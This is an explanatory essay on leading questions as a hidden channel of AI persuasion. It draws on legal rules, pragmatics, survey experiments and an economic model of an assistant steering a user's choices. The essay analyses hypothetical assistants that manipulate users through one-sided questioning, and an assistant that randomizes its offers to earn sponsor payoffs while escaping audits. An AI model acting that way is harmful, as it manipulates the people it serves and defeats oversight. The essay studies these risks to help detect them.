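# Leading questions as a hidden channel of AI persuasion

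## What makes a question leading, and how questions can steer

A leading question is a question whose wording suggests the answer the asker expects or wants. Courts restrict such questions, survey designers try to remove them and research interviewers learn to avoid them, because the answer may reflect the asker more than the person answering. The same concern applies to chatbots and AI interviewers built on large language models (LLMs), because they ask questions as well as answer them. Through their questions, these systems can influence what someone believes or does without explicitly recommending a belief or choice.

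Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is thinking of leaving her job at a large insurance company for a post at a small software firm, and that she can't decide. The assistant offers to help her think it through. It asks her five questions, one at a time, and thanks her for each answer:

- How long could you live on your savings if the new job did not work out?
- What do you know about the firm's finances?
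- Which benefits, if any, would you give up by leaving?
- If the hours turned out longer than promised, how would that affect your family?
- How easily could you get your old job back?

All five questions are about what could go wrong if she leaves. The assistant never asks why she wants to go, what she might learn at the new firm, or what she would lose by spending another five years at the insurer. Yet it never recommends staying, each question is polite, and a sensible friend might ask any of them. An assistant with the opposite slant could have asked what she would regret not trying, and sounded just as kind.

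People do bring decisions like this to chatbots. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in roughly 38,000 of those someone asked what they should do in their own life. The University of Michigan's *People Are Asking AI Models for Life Advice. Is That Prudent?* reports that 26% of the advice-seeking, or about 10,000 conversations, concerned career and professional development. These figures don't measure how often Claude replied with questions of its own, or whether those questions favored one answer.

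### Five ways of steering

Small changes to the job dialogue show five ways to steer with questions: the wording, the answers offered, the choice of subjects, the order of those subjects, and the feedback on each answer.

The assistant could instead have asked, "What will you do when your savings run out?" This question presupposes, or takes for granted, that the savings will run out, so the user accepts that idea if she answers by describing a plan. In *Leading Questions*, a study of what makes survey questions lead, Scott and Steward (2018) note that such presumptions encourage people to gloss over them. Other questions make the desired answer more obvious. In an interview transcript on *Phrasing Questions and Other Techniques*, a University of Toronto Scarborough teaching page, a woman mentions that her husband is 22 years older than she is. The interviewer asks, "You don't care about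 the difference of age, do you?" and she agrees that she doesn't. The page's neutral version is "How do you feel about the age difference?"

An option-posing question supplies the possible answers, including yes or no, instead of asking for an answer in the person's own words. "Is it mainly the money that worries you, or the job security?" gives the user two worries to pick from. A user who is mostly excited would have to reject the question to say so. Scott and Steward describe a Levi's advertisement reporting that 90% of college students said the company's 501 jeans were "in". The students had chosen from a list in which the 501s were the only blue jeans.

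The five original questions steer only through their choice of subject. Seuren (2018) points out in *Questioning in Court*, a study of American lawyers at work, that any question sets an agenda by fixing the topic and the kind of reply that is due. Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022) make a similar point about research interviews in *Clean Language Interviewing* and add that people typically don't notice what a question suggests to them. Their source for this second claim dates from 1950, so it deserves some caution. Still, an omitted subject is probably harder to notice than anything else on the list, since there is no sentence to object to.

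The order of subjects can matter even when the list is fair. The assistant might cover the new job's attractions first, then all the risks, and then ask, "So how do you feel about moving now?" while the risks are fresh in her mind. Scott and Steward recount a 1985 trademark dispute in which a survey asked whether Shoney's was a "Big Boy" restaurant. Respondents had already heard "Big Boy" six times in the previous few questions, and the court concluded that this had set up their answer.

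The assistant can also steer through how it responds to her replies. It might call each worry "a really thoughtful point" and ignore each hope, or respond to a hope by asking again whether she is sure, which hints that her first answer was wrong. Anthropic has measured a related behavior, sycophancy, meaning undue agreement or praise. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company reports that an automatic classifier found it in 9% of guidance conversations, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). But that classifier looked for a general failure to push back or speak frankly. Feedback steers when the assistant praises one kind of answer more than another, and an overall rate of sycophancy would not show that difference.

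A checker could spot loaded wording or a short list of answers by reading one question, but would have to read across the conversation to spot missing topics, a slanted order of questions or uneven praise.

### What courts count as leading

*Rule 611(c)* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010) covers leading questions in US federal trials. Lawyers should not ask leading questions on direct examination, when they question a witness their own side has called, except as necessary to develop the testimony. Judges ordinarily allow such questions on cross-examination, when the other side's lawyer questions the witness, and also when a lawyer has had to call a hostile witness.

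The rule doesn't define a leading question. According to the National Association of Attorneys General in *Is a Closed-Ended Question Inherently a Leading Question?* (2021), most courts use the definition in Black's Law Dictionary, a "question that suggests the answer to the person being interrogated". Some jurisdictions have their own definitions. Section 764 of the California Evidence Code (1965) defines a leading question as one that suggests the answer "that the examining party desires", and the DC Courts use nearly the same words.

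Black's also singles out questions that a witness can answer with a mere yes or no, which has caused much confusion. Most jurisdictions hold that a yes/no question is not leading in itself. In *People v. Williams* (1997), the California Supreme Court asked whether the examiner was obviously suggesting only one answer. Iowa's courts have ruled both ways on yes/no questions since the 1800s.

Mazzara (2013), in *Leading Questions on Direct and Cross-Examination*, names two dangers of leading a witness on direct examination. The question may give the witness a false memory, or a friendly witness may simply repeat the lawyer's version of events. Leading is allowed on cross-examination because the law assumes the witness is less susceptible to suggestion, as the textbook chapter *Leading Questions* explains. When that assumption fails, the permission no longer applies. For example, if a patient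 suing for malpractice calls the doctor to the stand, the doctor's own lawyer should not be allowed to lead the doctor, even though the questioning is called cross-examination.

The same question can be proper or improper depending on who asks it and who answers. A chatbot's user is much more like a friendly witness, because she came for help, has no opposing interest to put her on guard, and has no one else there to object.

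Even on cross-examination, the assumption is open to doubt. Wheatcroft (2015), in *Rethinking Leading*, distinguishes a "non-directive" leading question ("Did the young woman who answered the door have long hair?") from a "directive" one, which states the answer and ends with "didn't she?" In an experiment by Wheatcroft and Sarah Woods, adult witnesses were significantly less accurate when asked the directive form, although the content was the same. Wheatcroft would ban that form, and answers the objection that cross-examiners would lose a long-established tool by saying that nobody ever had a right to question witnesses in a way that makes their testimony unreliable. The experiment compared the two kinds of leading question with each other, and Wheatcroft notes that the non-directive kind had still to be tested against fully open questions.

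Whether a question is leading also depends on what the witness has already said. Seuren studied 649 questions and answers from the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, whom the jury acquitted of murdering Trayvon Martin. Lawyers examining their own witnesses tended to reserve questions in statement form ("so you were hearing more than one voice?") for things already in evidence. When a prosecutor said "and then you heard a shot" to a witness who had not yet mentioned one, he broke off, apologized, and asked her to tell the court what she heard. This is only one trial, but it supports Seuren's view that leading is better understood as a matter of degree. In the job dialogue, "So the pay cut worries you?" is a leading question unless the user has already said as much, so a reader needs the earlier messages to tell whether it is leading or a fair summary.

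### What survey researchers count as leading

Lawyers object to leading questions because the questioner, rather than the witness, is supplying the testimony. Survey researchers worry that leading questions will push answers across a whole sample away from the truth in the same direction.

Scott and Steward collected 15 definitions of a leading question from books on marketing research and public opinion. One definition, for example, is a question that gives "a strong cue or expectation" about how to answer. They found most of the definitions circular, since they define a leading question as one that leads. To apply such a definition, researchers would have to test every question in a separate study before the main study. Scott and Steward instead call a question leading if it contains "a mechanism potentially capable of systematically biasing responses", and they list 12 such mechanisms.

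For AI systems, this definition has a clear advantage over California's wording, because nobody has to establish what a chatbot desires. But it is too broad, since "potentially capable" could cover almost anything and the 12 mechanisms include earlier questions and the respondent's knowledge of who is paying for the survey. It seems clearer to use "leading" only for wording that suggests an answer, and another term for the slant of a whole series of questions.

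AI researchers also use the term "leading question" for some questions that users ask chatbots. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations with chatbots, applies it to a patient's question about whether a specific drug will work for a condition, rather than which drug would be best, because the question may draw agreement from the model. In that case the user sways the model, the reverse of the job dialogue.

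### Leading questions and directional questioning

Directional questioning is a pattern of questions that moves people towards one conclusion more than a neutral set would, whether or not any single question is leading. The job dialogue follows this pattern, though none of its five questions has leading wording.

A leading question can also be helpful. Suppose a user pastes in her new contract, which has no sick pay, and the AI asks, "There's no sick pay in this, is there?" The question is leading by any court's definition, but it points her to a true and useful fact. If the rest of the conversation is even-handed, one question like that doesn't make it one-sided.

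The difficult part of the definition is "a neutral set". It could mean equal numbers of questions for and against leaving, but that would be a bad standard if the software firm were close to bankruptcy, because an assistant that has alarming information ought to ask about it. Judging the direction of a set of questions therefore requires a view of what a fair-minded questioner would have asked given the same facts, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about that.

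Narrowing a conversation is not in itself a fault in a question. A clarifying question such as "Is the offer in writing?" briefly excludes every other topic, and a doctor who asks about fever and then about a stiff neck is narrowing down a diagnosis. The New Jersey Supreme Court made the general point in *State v. Abbott* (1961), where the trial judge had barred the question "At any time did you intentionally strike anybody with this ax?" as leading. The higher court considered the question perfectly proper, remarking that "In a sense every question is 'leading'" and that a trial would get nowhere if questions did not lead. Under its test, a question is ordinarily improper only if it suggests what the answer should be or contains facts that ought to come from the witness.

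Moving from broad to narrow questions can even prevent leading. Scott and Steward describe "funneling", in which an interviewer first asks "Have you seen any commercials for automobiles?" and only then asks about brands, so the later question cannot influence the first answer.

One useful check is whether different answers would have led to different questions. A doctor's next question depends on whether the patient has a fever. If a user who is considering leaving her job at an insurance company says that she has three years of savings and a written promise of her old job back, and the assistant just moves on to the next risk, then something other than her answers is narrowing the conversation. Teaching questions also fail this check, since a teacher who walks a pupil through a proof knows where it ends. But the pupil can test each step of the proof, while the user has no comparable way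 to confirm that leaving her job is a mistake.

### Answers, memories, attitudes and choices

If the assistant's questions do affect the user, they could do so in at least four ways. They might change her answer but not her private opinion, if she finds it easier to agree that the offer is too risky. They might change her memory, so that after being asked how it would feel to give up the promotion her manager promised, she remembers a promise that nobody made. They might change her attitude, so that she values security more than she did and would still say so to someone else next month. And they might change her choice, so that she turns the offer down.

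A question that changes someone's answer, memory, attitude or behavior does not necessarily change the others. In Mazzara's example, a witness who repeats the lawyer's words has changed an answer but may still have the original memory. The user could decline the offer because she is tired of thinking about it, without any change in her attitudes, or she could grow fonder of security and leave anyway. Different answers to two wordings of a poll question are not enough to show that either wording would change what people do.

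Researchers need an experiment to find out whether questions caused any such change. They assign people to different questions at random, so the groups start out alike on average and they can attribute any difference larger than chance would produce to the questions. A control group doesn't get the questions being tested, which shows what people would have said or done anyway. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes the survey version, in which two random halves of a sample get different wordings.

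To test the job dialogue, researchers could randomly assign people to answer either the five questions about risk or five questions split between risks and attractions. A group that answered no questions would be a poorer comparison, because any difference might come simply from having to think the decision through.

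## Theory: how a question can persuade without asserting anything

An experiment on the job dialogue could show that five questions about risk made people more likely to stay at the insurer, but not how the questions did this. Philosophers of language have explained how listeners take on what a question assumes. Political scientists have explained how a question affects which of their own thoughts people draw on to answer it. More recently, economists have modeled how an assistant can influence a choice just by deciding which options the user compares.

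### What a question takes for granted

*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) describes the information that people in a conversation treat as shared. Something is common ground when everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. To presuppose something is to act as if it is already common ground.

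Speakers often presuppose things their listeners don't already know. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but Alice obviously takes it for granted and is in a position to know, so he adds it to their common ground and carries on. He might even reject the excuse ("She can take a bus") while still accepting that she has a sister.

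Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called this process accommodation. When someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the conversation immediately gains that presupposition, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. He also notes that debaters try to exploit accommodation, hoping their opponents will start to presuppose parts of the case they are arguing against.

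Questions are well suited to this because they make no claim for the user to deny. If the assistant asks what she will do when her savings run out, even the answer "I have no idea" doesn't challenge the assumption that they will. She can still object, and may well, since she knows more about her savings than the assistant does. Objecting is harder if it asks, "How would you cope with another round of layoffs at the firm?" The assistant might have read about an earlier round, and she can't tell from the question whether there was one. If Stalnaker is right about why Bob believes the sister exists, presuppositions should have the most influence where the user knows little and thinks the assistant knows a lot.

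Some philosophers reject the common-ground theory. Von Fintel (2000), in *What Is Presupposition Accommodation?*, quotes Burton-Roberts's verdict that it is "quite simply wrong", because people mention their sisters without assuming the listener already knows of them. Stalnaker answers that a speaker need only expect the sister's existence to be shared information just after speaking. Gerald Gazdar's complaint is harder to dismiss. If listeners add missing presuppositions to the common ground whenever a sentence needs them, it is hard to see what example could count against the theory. Stalnaker replies that he was describing what speakers take for granted rather than offering a definition of presupposition for others to refute. That seems fair, but it means that the useful predictions are about when listeners accommodate a presupposition in this way and when they refuse.

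A listener can also accommodate a presupposition without believing it. If Alice asks "How old is he?" about Bob's baby daughter, Bob can correct her, but Stalnaker allows that a listener may let a false presupposition pass when it doesn't matter to the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) says Stalnaker treats belief as the default form of acceptance, with exceptions. It also describes a rival view on which common ground consists of normative states, such as commitments, rather than states of mind. On either view, a user who answers the question about layoffs without objecting may not believe there were any.

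Experiments give the theory some support. *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them* reports three that compared German sentences asserting a piece of information with sentences presupposing it through words such as "too" and "again". Readers perceived the presuppositions as more persuasive when the information was new to the conversation, which is when they would have had to accommodate it. People also seem to hold askers responsible for what they presuppose. *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that people judge questions like "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" to be lies if the asker believes the presupposition is false.

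### Why is the assistant asking?

A question can also suggest something that it doesn't presuppose. Stalnaker's theory builds on the work of Paul Grice, who treated conversation as a series of purposeful acts by people who recognize each other's purposes. A listener who sees conversation this way will assume that a cooperative asker has a reason to ask. If an assistant asks, "What do you know about the firm's finances?", the question presupposes nothing alarming, but a user who trusts the assistant may conclude that it has seen something alarming.

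If this inference matters, it should fail when the listener thinks the asker is trying to mislead. Dodd and Bradshaw tested this on presuppositions in *Leading Questions and Memory*. Participants watched slides of an accident and were then asked leading questions about it. They later "remembered" the presupposed facts when the questions had no named source, but the effect disappeared when the experimenters attributed the questions to the defendant's lawyer. In a second experiment, participants also accepted presuppositions from a neutral bystander's account. A chatbot with an undisclosed commercial interest would have a motive to mislead, like the lawyer, but its users would probably trust it as they would the bystander.

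Even without trust or presupposition, a question may affect what people believe, because people judge information to be truer when they have seen it before. In *"Questioning" the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) ran three preregistered experiments to test whether presenting largely unknown information as questions would prevent this effect. The question form reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking "Is the firm short of cash?" may therefore make it slightly more believable that the firm is short of cash, though less so than stating it would.

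### Which thoughts come to mind

None of the five original questions about the job assumes bad news, and a user might draw no conclusions about why the assistant asked them. The questions could still influence her by reminding her of some of her own reasons and not others.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, wanted to explain why only about half of people give the same answer when an interviewer repeats a question months later. They argue that most people don't have a finished opinion waiting for the interviewer. What people have is a mixture of "considerations", meaning reasons for favoring one side of an issue or the other. The model has three axioms:

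- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- They answer by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment.
- Which considerations are salient is partly a matter of chance, but recent thoughts are somewhat more likely to come up.

In May, one teacher in their data strongly favored more government spending, citing a crisis in education. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts, saying government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview.

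In the job dialogue, suppose the user has six reasons to leave and four to stay, all equally important. Score each reason to leave as +1 and each reason to stay as −1. If she thought of all ten, the average would be +0.2 and she would lean towards leaving. If, after five questions about risk, she thinks of all four reasons to stay but only one to leave, the average falls to −0.6. She has learned nothing new and still has all ten reasons. Zaller and Feldman call this kind of influence "persuasion by framing". It depends on ambivalence, since a user with ten reasons to leave and none to stay would average +1 whichever ones she recalled. They cite survey experiments in which the order of questions mainly affected people with mixed feelings.

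Zaller and Feldman's evidence comes from a 1987 pilot study, which interviewed 457 people in May and 360 in June. Some people answered a policy question and then described what had gone through their minds. Others discussed the main ideas in the question before answering. Among those who talked first, roughly 75% showed some sign of conflict on each of the three issues, compared with 36% to 48% of those who answered first. The direction of people's remarks correlated with their answers at about 0.40 when the remarks came before the answer and 0.70 when they came after. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to coding errors, but people who have just given an answer may also want to justify it, so the lower figure is the safer estimate. They acknowledge that neither correlation proves that the thoughts caused the answers.

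One of Zaller and Feldman's predictions failed. If quick answers come from a small sample of considerations, making people stop and think should enlarge the sample and make their answers steadier. In the repeat interviews, their answers were no steadier, and those of less politically aware people were less steady. The comparison was flawed because only people in the answer-first group could say they had no interest in the issue, and many of the less aware did. But Zaller and Feldman also consider an explanation from experiments by Tim Wilson and colleagues, who found that asking people for reasons made their stated attitudes less reliable. Wilson's group suggested that the request brings up too many thoughts and too few feelings. If so, even a balanced set of questions about the job could distort the user's decision. She might talk at length about salary and pensions, which are easy to put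 into words, and forget how much she dreads Monday mornings.

A rival theory holds that people update a running judgment as they learn things and recall it when someone asks. In that case, whatever is on their minds when they are asked need not matter much. Zaller and Feldman reply that researchers had found such running judgments about people but not about policies, which are too numerous and obscure to keep track of. This reply is less convincing for a career decision that someone has been worrying about for weeks. Zaller later wrote that the fuller model in his 1992 book overlooks some less conventional attitudes that are harder to shape. The accessibility model probably applies best when the user has just started thinking about a decision.

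### Which options the user compares

In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) show how an assistant could affect a user's choice without changing her tastes or reminding her of anything. Their model has *n* items, such as restaurants. Each item has a value to the user, which neither she nor the assistant knows at the start, and a separate payoff to the assistant, which the assistant does know. The payoff could be money, but the economists also mention goals such as safety or diversity.

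A question partitions the items still available into groups. For example, "Casual or fine dining?" divides restaurants into two groups. The user learns only the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. If there is a tie, she picks the group that suits the assistant. The assistant then divides the chosen group with another question, and they continue until she has picked a single item.

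Suppose a user would value four restaurants at A = 6, B = 8, C = 2 and D = 0. If the assistant asks "A, or something else?", she compares 6 with the average of the other three, (8 + 2 + 0)/3 = 3.33, and takes A. If it asks "B, or something else?", she compares 8 with (6 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2.67 and takes B. Her tastes are the same in both conversations, and each time she chooses the option she values more.

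| First question | What she compares | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| A, or something else? | 6 with 3.33 | A |
| B, or something else? | 8 with 2.67 | B |
| A or B, or one of the others? | 7 with 1 | B |
| C, or something else? | 2 with 4.67 | A or B, depending on the next question |

No sequence of questions will get her to C. The four restaurants have an average value of 4, so however the assistant divides them, at least one group must average 4 or more. She picks the group with the highest average, so the average of the restaurants still under consideration never falls. She must therefore end up with a restaurant worth at least 4, which rules out C and D. In general, the user never ends up with an item below the overall average (Proposition 1 of the paper).

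That only partly protects her. A user who valued B at 9, A at 3 and the others at nothing could still end up with A, which is worth a third as much to her as B. She also wouldn't notice. Banchio and colleagues prove that the user never regrets which group she chose in an earlier round, even given what she has learned since. Someone who took A because it beat "something else" has no reason to complain, so a survey of user satisfaction would miss the steering.

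Advertising is one source of the assistant's payoffs. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) models a platform that can show a sponsored question or suggestion before it auctions an advertisement. In the paper's example, a user wants running shoes, and one advertiser sells professional trail shoes while another sells road shoes for beginners. The platform can show one of two suggestions, such as "I am looking for trail running shoes", and advertisers learn something about what she wants from whether she clicks on it.

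### Why the assistant would vary its questions

Suppose the assistant earns $10 if the user picks restaurant C, $5 for A, $2 for D and $1 for B. With the user above, it can earn at most $5, by steering her to A. Banchio and colleagues score a policy by dividing what it earns by the most an assistant could earn if it knew the user's tastes. They then look for the policy whose lowest score across all possible users is as high as possible.

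Any fixed plan can do badly. If the assistant always offers C first and then A, the user above rejects C and then accepts A, by 6 to 4. But another user might value A at 3, B at 9, and C and D at 0. Her overall average is 3, so "A, or something else?" would have produced a tie, and she would have ended up with A. Offering C first removes a worthless item and raises the average of the rest to 4. A is now below average, so she rejects it and ends up with B, and the assistant earns $1 instead of $5.

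Offering A first can also fail. A user who values C at 3, B at 9 and the others at 0 would reject A, after which the assistant could no longer lead them to C. It would earn $1 when it could have earned $10. More generally, Theorem 1 shows that for any fixed plan that does not open with the most profitable item, some user would leave the assistant with the worst possible ratio. Opening with the most profitable item is only a little safer. If restaurant B paid a cent rather than a dollar, the ratio for every fixed plan could be close to zero.

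The assistant can protect itself by choosing its first offer at random. With these payoffs, the paper's formula gives probabilities of about 49% for C, 43% for A, 8% for D, and zero for B. Whatever the user's tastes, the assistant's expected earnings are then at least 54% of the most it could have made. The guarantee is weakest when all the items but one pay equally well and the last pays almost nothing. The user may then accept only one of the *n* − 1 profitable items, and the assistant doesn't know which. Picking one at random succeeds with probability 1/(*n* − 1), and no policy can guarantee a better ratio in every case. In this worst case, the guaranteed ratio is a third for four items and 5% for 21.

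Banchio and colleagues prove that the assistant in this model can get its best guarantee with fairly blunt questions, which propose one item at a time against "something else". Opening with a broader question such as "Casual or fine dining?" never improves on this. But they assume that the assistant knows nothing about the user's tastes. An assistant that knew them fully would need only one question and would have no reason to randomize. Real assistants can learn a lot about a user from earlier conversations, so they are somewhere between these extremes.

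A single transcript is therefore weak evidence. If the assistant suggested A and the user accepted, an honest assistant that guessed she would like A could have produced the same conversation as a dishonest one. The dishonest assistant differs in that it never offers B first, but an auditor can see this only by sampling many conversations from the same starting point. Variation between those conversations would not show that the assistant was neutral, since the policy that best serves its own payoffs would also produce variation.

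In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio draws the lesson for transparency that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, so some unpredictability is essential. But this does not seem to be a reason for secrecy. The guarantee holds for every possible user, and the user in the model doesn't respond to the assistant's strategy, so the assistant could publish the figures of 49%, 43% and 8% and earn exactly as much as before.

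### What the path model assumes about the user

The steering works because the user judges "something else" by the average of the options in it. If she judged each group by its best option, she would compare A's 6 with B's 8, choose "something else", and keep choosing the group with B in it until only B was left. Real people probably do something in between. A person who hears "something else" may think of a typical alternative, or of the best one she can remember.

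She is also short-sighted, in that she picks the group that looks best now and doesn't consider what the next question might reveal. A more patient user would turn down A to find out what else there was, or would ask for the whole list.

The outcome is very different if the user already knows that she would value B at 8 and that she can book it elsewhere. Banchio and colleagues treat this as an outside option, so she leaves if every group she is offered is worth less to her than what she can get without the assistant. If the assistant asks "A, or something else?", the two choices are worth 6 and 3.33 to her, so she leaves and the assistant earns nothing. If it asked "A, B, or one of the others?", she would stay and choose B. An assistant that doesn't know its user's outside option does best by mixing single proposals with lists like this one and giving every item some chance of appearing.

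A user's ignorance of her options has the opposite effect. Up to this point the assistant has had to include every item somewhere, if only under "something else". If it can leave items out, and the user has no outside option and doesn't know what is missing, its best policy is to show her only the most profitable item. She then takes C, which she values at 2, and loses the protection of Proposition 1. In the job dialogue the assistant also left things out, but the user knew she could stay or go. The path model is therefore of little use for understanding that decision, and much more useful for a search for a hotel, a lawyer or a pension fund, where the user relies on the assistant to tell her what the options are.

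### Telling the accounts apart

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of a conversation at a time. If they told participants that the insurer was paying for the assistant, the effect of presuppositions should shrink, as it did with Dodd and Bradshaw's lawyer. But Zaller and Feldman's axioms don't depend on the asker's motives, because a question about savings brings savings to mind whoever asks it.

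Another test is to reword a question while keeping its subject. Only the presupposition account predicts that "How would you cope with another round of layoffs?" will have a larger effect than "How would you cope with a layoff?" It also predicts that some people will come to believe that the firm has laid off staff before, and will still believe it after the conversation moves on.

The accessibility model predicts a persuasive effect even when every question is neutrally worded and the user forms no new beliefs about the facts. The effect should be largest among people with mixed feelings, and questions about the new job's attractions should reverse it by reminding them of the reasons they had neglected.

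If the assistant is controlling the path, the order of its offers should change what people choose even when their ratings of the options stay the same. As long as it hides nothing, nobody should end up with an option they rate below the average of the set. The effect should also disappear when people see all the options side by side. The user who accepted restaurant A would switch to B after reading the full list, but a list of options would not correct a user's false belief that layoffs had happened.

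## Survey experiments on wording, answer options and order

Since at least 1941, survey researchers have run split-ballot experiments, which give random halves of a sample different versions of a question. With 500 people in each half, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 percentage points, so a 30-point gap is much stronger evidence than a 3-point gap that the change in the question affected the answers.

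The design measures only a net effect. If a new wording moved 50 people towards yes and 50 others towards no, the two halves of the sample would still give matching results. The design also can't show which individuals the wording moved, because nobody answers both versions.

### Changing the words

In 1941, Rugg published an experiment that asked some Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asked others whether it should "forbid" them. Macmillan's textbook page *It Depends How You Ask* reports that far more people said no to "allow" than yes to "forbid", although not allowing a speech would seem to be the same as forbidding it.

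The Many Labs project later repeated 13 psychology experiments, including this one, in 36 samples totaling 6,344 people. Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, according to *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report in *Lack of replication or generalization?* that the difference between "forbid" and "allow" held across ten countries and seven languages.

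Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested whether questions using the two verbs measure different attitudes. In two experiments, one on environmental issues and one on ethnic groups, they measured the same attitude. The difference seems to arise when people turn that attitude into an answer. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports that people are readier to say "no, not forbid" than "yes, allow". Someone with mild doubts about the speeches can therefore answer no to both questions, because declining to forbid them commits her to less than allowing them does.

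Other words work only on some audiences. In 1974, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion in their town. 65.8% said yes when asked whether he should "be allowed to speak", compared with 71.7% when asked whether he should "be allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in 11 countries and found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They conclude that the word "freedom" increases agreement only where people especially prize freedom. They judged how much people prize it partly from a European survey of values and partly from the words of national anthems, which seem an unreliable guide to what people care about.

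The biggest effect of a change in wording comes from the General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago. It asks whether the country spends too much money on various problems, too little, or about the right amount, and it describes some of the problems in two ways. Smith and Son (2019), in *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018*, give the percentages who said "too little" in 2018:

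| First description | Too little | Second description | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | 73.2% | Welfare | 23.6% |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | 54.7% | Assistance to big cities | 21.7% |
| Halting the rising crime rate | 69.3% | Law enforcement | 54.0% |
| Improving the condition of Blacks | 56.9% | Assistance to Blacks | 48.5% |
| Dealing with drug addiction | 70.7% | Drug rehabilitation | 65.6% |

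The gap in responses between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" was between 38 and 50 points in all 22 surveys that used both descriptions from 1984 to 2018. Smith and Son attribute the wording effects for cities and crime to people liking descriptions that promise results. "Solving the problems of the big cities" presupposes that the money would solve them.

That can't explain the gap for welfare, since "assistance to the poor" promises no result either. In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith considered whether "welfare" is a code word for race, and found that racial attitudes were about as closely related to answers about the poor as to answers about welfare. Smith favors the explanation that "welfare" makes people think of waste. In 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high were less likely than others to want more spending on welfare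 but more likely to want more spending on the poor. This evidence is indirect, because the survey had no question about government waste. The link between taxes and welfare also disappeared in 1985, which Smith regards as an outlier.

The word "welfare" does not always have this effect. In June 2024, the polling company YouGov asked 1,105 US adults questions about either "government welfare" or "government assistance", and found no significant difference between the two wordings. Neither phrase mentions the poor, unlike one of the phrases in the General Social Survey. YouGov also asked about fraud and efficiency, which would have brought waste to mind whichever phrase people read.

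### Adding a reason

A question can also include an argument for one answer. In another experiment, YouGov split a British sample into three groups and asked about the European Convention on Human Rights. It asked one group whether they agreed that the UK should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out of the country", and another whether they agreed that it should remain "so that everyone can enjoy strict legal protection of their fundamental human rights". The third group simply chose between leaving and remaining.

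| Question | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, to control borders | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Remain, to protect rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| Withdraw or stay | 20% | 48% | 32% |

The argument about borders raised support for leaving by 18 points over the neutral question. The argument about rights raised support for staying by 13 points but hardly changed support for leaving, so most of the extra support probably came from people who would otherwise have given neither answer. This fits YouGov's reason for choosing the subject, which was that few people have strong views on it. But the first two groups agreed or disagreed with a statement, while the third chose between two options, so some of the effect may come from the answer format rather than the arguments.

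### Supplying the answers

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or answer yes whatever its content. To measure it, YouGov asked one group whether they agreed that the British government was not doing enough to help the people of Ukraine, and 22% agreed. Adding "or disagree" made little difference (24%). When the choices were "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", 17% said "too little". YouGov attributes this drop of five to seven points to acquiescence, but the last version also offered a middle answer, which might have attracted people who would otherwise have agreed.

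A cleaner test reverses the statement, so that people who say yes to everything contradict themselves. Hill and Roberts used such reversals in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports their finding that acquiescence could raise the estimated prevalence of some conspiratorial beliefs by 50% or more. An increase of 50% might make a belief held by 20% of people appear to be held by 30%.

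A list of answers can have a larger effect than either of these. *Other problems with polls*, a psychology teaching page, describes a study in which Schuman and Presser asked people what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. "To think for themselves" was picked by 61.5% of people when it was on a list, but mentioned by only 4.6% when they had to come up with their own answers. It is not obvious which number, if either, is the true one, since a list can remind people of something they value but take for granted. In the job dialogue, a user who picks "job security" from two worries might never have raised it herself.

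Even with a fixed list, studies have repeatedly found that more people endorse each item when they answer yes or no to each one than when they tick those that apply, as Pew Research Center (2019) notes in a report on its own experiment with 4,581 US adults. In a survey described by the political science site Good Authority, support for more border patrols rose from 46% to 67% after a switch to separate questions between 2017 and 2019. Opinion may also have changed in those two years. Good Authority raises the possibility that separate questions lead people to express attitudes they don't really have. An assistant that asks about five risks one at a time will probably hear about more worries than one that lists all five and asks which of them matter.

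Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) draws on Schuman and Presser's experiments to advise surveyors who want informed opinion to offer a "don't know" option. Without it, people who haven't thought about the subject have to pick a side, and the wording may determine which one they pick. A middle answer is for people who have thought about the subject and want no change. The question "Would you rather take the offer or turn it down?" includes neither option.

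Numerical scales can suggest what is normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched, giving some a scale of mostly low amounts and others a scale of mostly high ones. People who aren't sure how much they watch can treat the middle of the scale as typical and place themselves near it. Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment in Many Labs, and it was one of the ten out of 13 that replicated. An assistant could do the same by asking, "Do you think about quitting twice a day, five times a day, or more?" A user who thinks about it once a week might conclude that she is unusually happy at work.

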